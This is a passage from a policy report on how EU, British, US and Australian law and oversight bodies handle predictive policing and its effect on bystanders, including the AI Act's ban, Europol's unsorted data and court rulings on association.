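Article 6 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, requires member states to make police distinguish clearly between data on different categories of people, such as:

- people whom police have serious grounds to believe have committed a crime or are about to
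- people with convictions
- victims and likely victims
- other parties, including witnesses, people with information, and "contacts or associates" of suspects and convicted people

In the invented shooting, D has a conviction, V is a victim, and W and F are other parties. V's sister, S, does not clearly fit any of these categories, because she is linked to V and not to D. The categories are only examples, so police could add one for relatives.

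The duty applies only "where applicable and as far as possible". It also covers only how police label data, so a force could correctly record V as a victim and still count the shooting towards V's score. *The Law Enforcement Directive*, an academic paper on the directive's conceptual problems, lists the categorisation of witnesses, suspects and victims among three issues that make it unclear how the law should work. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *The Law Enforcement Directive* (2026), which looked at all the member states, found problems with compliance and supervision.

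Britain's version is in section 38 of the Data Protection Act, under *Part 3 Law enforcement processing* (2018). It has a similar list and a similar qualification, but does not mention contacts or associates. Two of its other duties may help bystanders more. Police must, as far as possible, separate facts from personal assessments, which should stop an officer's opinion that someone is in a gang from appearing as a fact. When police share data, they must also give the recipient enough information to judge how reliable it is, and tell the recipient promptly if it turns out to be wrong. A landlord who received London's gang list had no such information. (The enforcement notice against that list relied on an older law, from 1998.)

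### What "solely" leaves out

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of personal data. The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

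One example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* is very close to guilt by association. A police tool predicts which children will commit violent or property crime, and a child's score can rise simply because a sibling or friend has a high one. Parents' scores can count too. Police then register and monitor the children and refer them to youth services. The Commission considers such a tool likely to be illegal. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, so a court could disagree.

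The word "solely" may let agencies avoid the ban by using something besides profiling, though the Commission says that the extra element must be "real, substantial and meaningful". Suppose a police force adds F's cannabis arrest to a score that comes almost entirely from F's link to D. The arrest is a verifiable fact about F, but it has nothing to do with the shooting. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment, so the force could argue that the ban doesn't cover its model.

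The ban is also limited to predictions of offending, so it does not cover models that predict who will be a victim. It does not cover predictions about places either, unless a system uses the crime rate where someone lives to profile that person. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban also excludes systems used only for national security, where a wrong label can have the worst consequences. The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

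The table shows how the ban would probably apply if European police ran some of the systems in this report:

| System | Banned? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model that scores children by their siblings' and friends' risk | Probably | The Commission's own example |
| Classifier for violence among people with gang-related arrests | Possibly | It predicts offending mostly from the network, but everyone in it has an arrest |
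| Chicago's version 1.0 | No | It predicted who would be killed |
| Bristol's child exploitation scores | No | They predicted who would be a victim |
| Boston's points for contacts | Probably not | People set the points, and staff add them up |
| London's gang list | Probably not | Officers chose the names |

The ban would therefore probably miss the London and Boston lists, for which there is the clearest evidence of harm to bystanders.

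AI systems that predict offending but fall outside the ban count as "high-risk". The people overseeing them must have the training and authority to question the results and stop the system if it does not work as intended. An amending law that took effect in July postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports, but the ban remains in force. Public authorities may have longer for systems they already use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a separate deadline for them, which the original Act set at August 2030.

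The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. An investigation found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data, and the justice ministry told the service to fix the algorithm or stop using it. The Commission's guidelines had cited OxRec as an example of the benefits of crime prediction.

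### American intelligence files

The main federal rule on police intelligence files is Part 23 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies to intelligence systems that receive certain federal funds. These systems may hold information about someone only if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in a crime and if the information is relevant to that crime. They may not record a person's political, religious or social associations unless these relate directly to the suspected crime. Staff must review each entry and delete it within five years unless they can show that it is still justified.

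This rule is close to the own-conduct rule in the previous section, and it helped Cristian Diaz Ortiz, whose 21 points in Boston all came from his contacts. But it defines reasonable suspicion loosely, as facts that give a trained officer a basis to believe there is "a reasonable possibility" of involvement. A 1998 clarification from the Justice Department also lets a file name people who are not suspects, such as a suspect's sister, if the information helps to identify a suspect. The sister's entry must carry a label saying that it has no criminal connotation, and police may not use it as grounds for suspecting her. The label protects her only if it stays attached when somebody exports the data.

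The rule does not require police to tell people that they are in a file. It also does not cover lists that a department builds without the federal money.

### Being near a suspect

In Ybarra v. Illinois (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that being near people suspected of crime does not by itself give police probable cause to search someone. Police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin, but they also searched the customers and found heroin on one of them, Ventura Ybarra.

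In Sibron v. New York (1968), an officer had watched Nelson Sibron talk to several known drug addicts over about eight hours but had not overheard any of the conversations. The US Supreme Court held that this did not justify searching him.

Courts can give association more weight when other facts support it. In Maryland v. Pringle (2003), police found cocaine behind the back-seat armrest of a car and a roll of cash in the glove compartment. None of the three men inside would say who owned the drugs, so an officer arrested all three. The Supreme Court upheld the arrest of Joseph Pringle, the front-seat passenger, because it was reasonable to infer that people sharing a small car with drugs and cash, unlike customers in a tavern, were in business together.

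By this reasoning, a link in a database should not be enough to justify a search. F's old arrest with D is weaker evidence about F than eight hours with drug addicts was about Sibron. But these cases restrict searches and arrests, and adding a name to a list is neither. They also offer little protection if officers can find another reason for a stop. Under Whren v. United States (1996), police may stop a driver for a traffic violation even if they want to investigate something else. Los Angeles officers used a similar method when they stopped people for jaywalking because they were on the points list.

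Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, doubts that reasonable suspicion, the constitutional standard for police stops, will restrain predictive tools at all. Courts judge whether officers had reasonable suspicion by the "totality of the circumstances", which can include tips, informants and an officer's own observations. The Supreme Court has refused to define the standard as a numerical probability. In the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), Joh predicts that courts will simply count algorithmic predictions among the circumstances.

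If that happens, a score could be used to get around Ybarra. A judge who would reject "he was once arrested with a murderer" might give some weight to "the system rated him high-risk", even if the rating was based only on that arrest. The judge would know that the two were the same evidence only after seeing how the score was calculated.

Joh also describes a "handoff problem", which is that nobody has settled what an officer should do with a prediction. An officer may remember alerts and act on them long after they have expired, which neither the designer nor the department intended.

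### Europol's unlabelled files

Europol, the EU's police agency, receives huge datasets from national forces. It may process data only on certain categories of people, including suspects, victims, witnesses and informants, according to JURIST's *EU data supervisor orders Europol to erase data on individuals* (2022). Europol often could not tell who belonged to a category until it had analysed the data, which could take years, and it kept everyone's data in the meantime.

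The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for EU bodies, opened an inquiry into Europol in April 2019 and formally admonished it in September 2020. Europol moved the data to a more secure environment but set no deadline for sorting it. On 3 January 2022, the supervisor ordered Europol to sort new datasets within six months and existing ones within 12, and to erase whatever it had not sorted by then (EDPS, 2022). In its published answers to common questions, the supervisor warned that people could otherwise be "wrongfully linked" to crime across the EU (EDPS, 2022).

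The order would have protected people who were in a dataset by chance, such as a suspect's dentist. It would have protected victims and witnesses less, because Europol may keep their data once it has labelled them as such.

In June 2022, before either deadline had passed, the European Parliament and the Council amended the law to give Europol new conditions for sorting the data it already held and to let it use some unsorted data to support ongoing investigations. The supervisor went to court, arguing that the amendment made the disputed practice legal after the fact and in effect cancelled the order. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)* (2023) explains why the lower court dismissed the case. The supervisor had to show that the amendment directly affected its own legal position, and the court found that its powers had not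 changed.

In May 2025 Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, an adviser to the higher court, recommended letting the case proceed (Riehle, 2025, *AG*). But the court rejected the challenge in November 2026 without deciding whether the amendment was lawful, according to Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*. Almost five years after the order, nobody had obtained a ruling on whether Europol may treat people's data this way.

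The dispute over Europol's data processing may grow. In July 2026 the campaign group Front-Lex asked the supervisor to ban any Europol processing that breaks EU law, according to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026). Two months later, Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) described plans to give the agency much wider access to personal data.

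### Children in New South Wales

Police in the Australian state of New South Wales ran the Suspect Targeting Management Plan from 2000. Officers chose people they thought likely to offend, assessed their risk, and repeatedly stopped them or visited their homes. The plan mainly targeted suspected repeat offenders, so most people on it were probably not bystanders, but its effect on families resembled that of Pasco County's programme.

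The state's Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, which investigates police misconduct, began examining the plan's use on children in 2018. Its interim report in 2020 covered 429 young people. Police records identified 72 per cent of them as possibly Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. The commission found signs of unreasonable surveillance, and the police revised the plan. In its final report, in October 2023, the commission was still highly critical of the revised version. The police stopped using the plan on under-18s.

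That result was better than the Europol order's, probably in part because the commission inspected a second time instead of accepting the revised plan on paper, as overseers often do. But the children targeted before then had spent years under a plan that began 18 years before the inquiry.

### Ethics committees in the West Midlands and Bristol

West Midlands Police take proposals for new data projects to an independent ethics committee, which publishes its advice. The committee can recommend that a project go ahead, change or stop, but the chief constable makes the decision. Dempsey wrote the primer on network analysis for it.

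In 2019 the committee reviewed a model meant to predict which known offenders would cause serious harm. It told the force that many questions remained unanswered, including whether the model was biased. The following year it considered a Home Office-funded model meant to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife. The developers had reported accuracy of up to 75 per cent, but then found a coding error. WIRED reported in August 2020 that the corrected figure for the West Midlands was between 14 and 19 per cent. The committee unanimously rejected the proposal to continue, and police never used the model.

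The developers, not the committee, found that error. But the force had to ask before using the model, so someone outside the project could object in time.

Avon and Somerset's committee had less effect. Wilding and Burgess found that in March 2016 it advised the force to tell the public why and how it was using predictive analytics. Records suggest that the committee did not discuss the subject after 2017. John Pegram did not hear of the force's offender app until 2023.

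### Who can stop a system?

Overseers differ most in whether they can give orders and how much they can see:

| Form of oversight | Power to stop a system | Access to its data | Notice and appeal for people listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data regulator (London, Europol) | Can order changes or erasure | Can demand records | Takes complaints, but people must first suspect they are listed |
| Inspector general (Chicago) | Recommends | Internal files and staff | None |
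| Court (Boston, Pasco) | Can make binding orders | Whatever the parties obtain | A hearing, for those who sue or face a case |
| Ethics committee (West Midlands) | Advises | Whatever the force submits | None |
| Press (Pasco, Bristol) | None | Leaks, interviews and records requests | Some people learn they were listed, but cannot appeal |
| Ban (AI Act) | Forbids use from the start | Depends on who enforces it | None from the ban itself |

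No form of oversight in the table reliably ensures that bystanders learn they are on a list. This weakens court oversight in particular, because people rarely sue over a score they don't know about. Diaz Ortiz saw the evidence only because the government used it to oppose his asylum claim.

The overseers have often needed each other. In London, Amnesty's concerns led the regulator to investigate and order better labelling, but the regulator left the list in place. Police removed most of the names only after Liberty sued, four years after Amnesty's report and a decade after the list began.

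Reviews also tend to come late:

| System | Launch | First independent review | Years | A fuller review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago's list | 2013 | RAND, 2016 | 3 | Inspector general, 2020 |
| London's gang list | 2012 | Amnesty and the Information Commissioner, 2018 | 6 | Mayor's Office, 2018 |
| Bristol's database | 2016 | Cardiff University, 2018, as one of several programmes | 2 | Social Finance, 2023 |

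The short gap for Bristol is a little misleading, because the Cardiff researchers were surveying several British scoring systems, not testing Bristol's. In 2021, officials from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation reviewed the Bristol project and warned that "legality is not the same as legitimacy". By the time the fuller reviews took place, Bristol's code had disappeared and Chicago's police had closed their programme.

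### Britain's tests of about 100 tools

The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, is examining around 100 AI tools that police already use, including some for predictive policing. Its chief executive, Andy Marsh, told Wilding and Burgess that the college would put the tools through "rigorous evaluation" and then spread the ones that work "like wildfire". Marsh previously ran Avon and Somerset Police, and announced in 2019 that predictive analytics would drive every part of that force within a year.

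National testing could prevent each force from repeating the same mistakes. But the college wants to promote these tools as well as test them, and whether it protects bystanders depends on how it decides that a tool works. For example, it would need to compare error rates by role to notice a model that looks accurate only because it identifies victims.

At the start of 2026 the government also created Police.AI to scrutinise police systems and help introduce them across the 43 forces. Liberty's *Predictive policing* argues that Police.AI needs legal powers and independence. Liberty also wants compulsory independent tests before any system is used, a named person responsible for every AI-assisted decision, and a right for people affected to know about and challenge these decisions. That right would fill the largest gap in the table, though police would presumably seek exceptions for live investigations.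 Avon and Somerset says it is looking for an independent party to review its models.

### Suspicion generated by AI in the United States

Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, is concerned that software will supply the grounds for police action instead of helping officers to find them. Border Patrol software scans number-plate records and flags cars with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to stop. Teams at the Department of Homeland Security flag people because of their financial activity.

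Another tool, built by Palantir for immigration officers, maps possible deportation targets and gives each address a confidence score. One officer testified that a raid had come from one of the tool's leads, but did not know what data the lead was based on. The score concerns where a target lives, but a raid also affects relatives, lodgers and neighbours.

Laperruque urges policymakers to act before such practices become normal. He points out that several drivers learned the real reason for their stop only by asking questions or through court proceedings. If police hide the software's role, a judge cannot apply even the flexible standard that Joh describes.

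Joh wants regulation to cover connected police technologies as a whole and to require an assessment of their costs and benefits before police use them, as regulators do for medicines. At the same workshop, Renée Cummings of the University of Virginia suggested an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Spitler's *Fighting Pre-Crime?* recommends publishing information about the algorithms and cites San José, California, which has adopted principles for its departments' use of AI.

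A regulator like those for medicines would review systems before they were used. In Chicago, London and Bristol, reviews came only after people had been listed. The regulator would need authority over points-based scoring and lists compiled by officers as well as AI, or a department could avoid review by going back to a spreadsheet.
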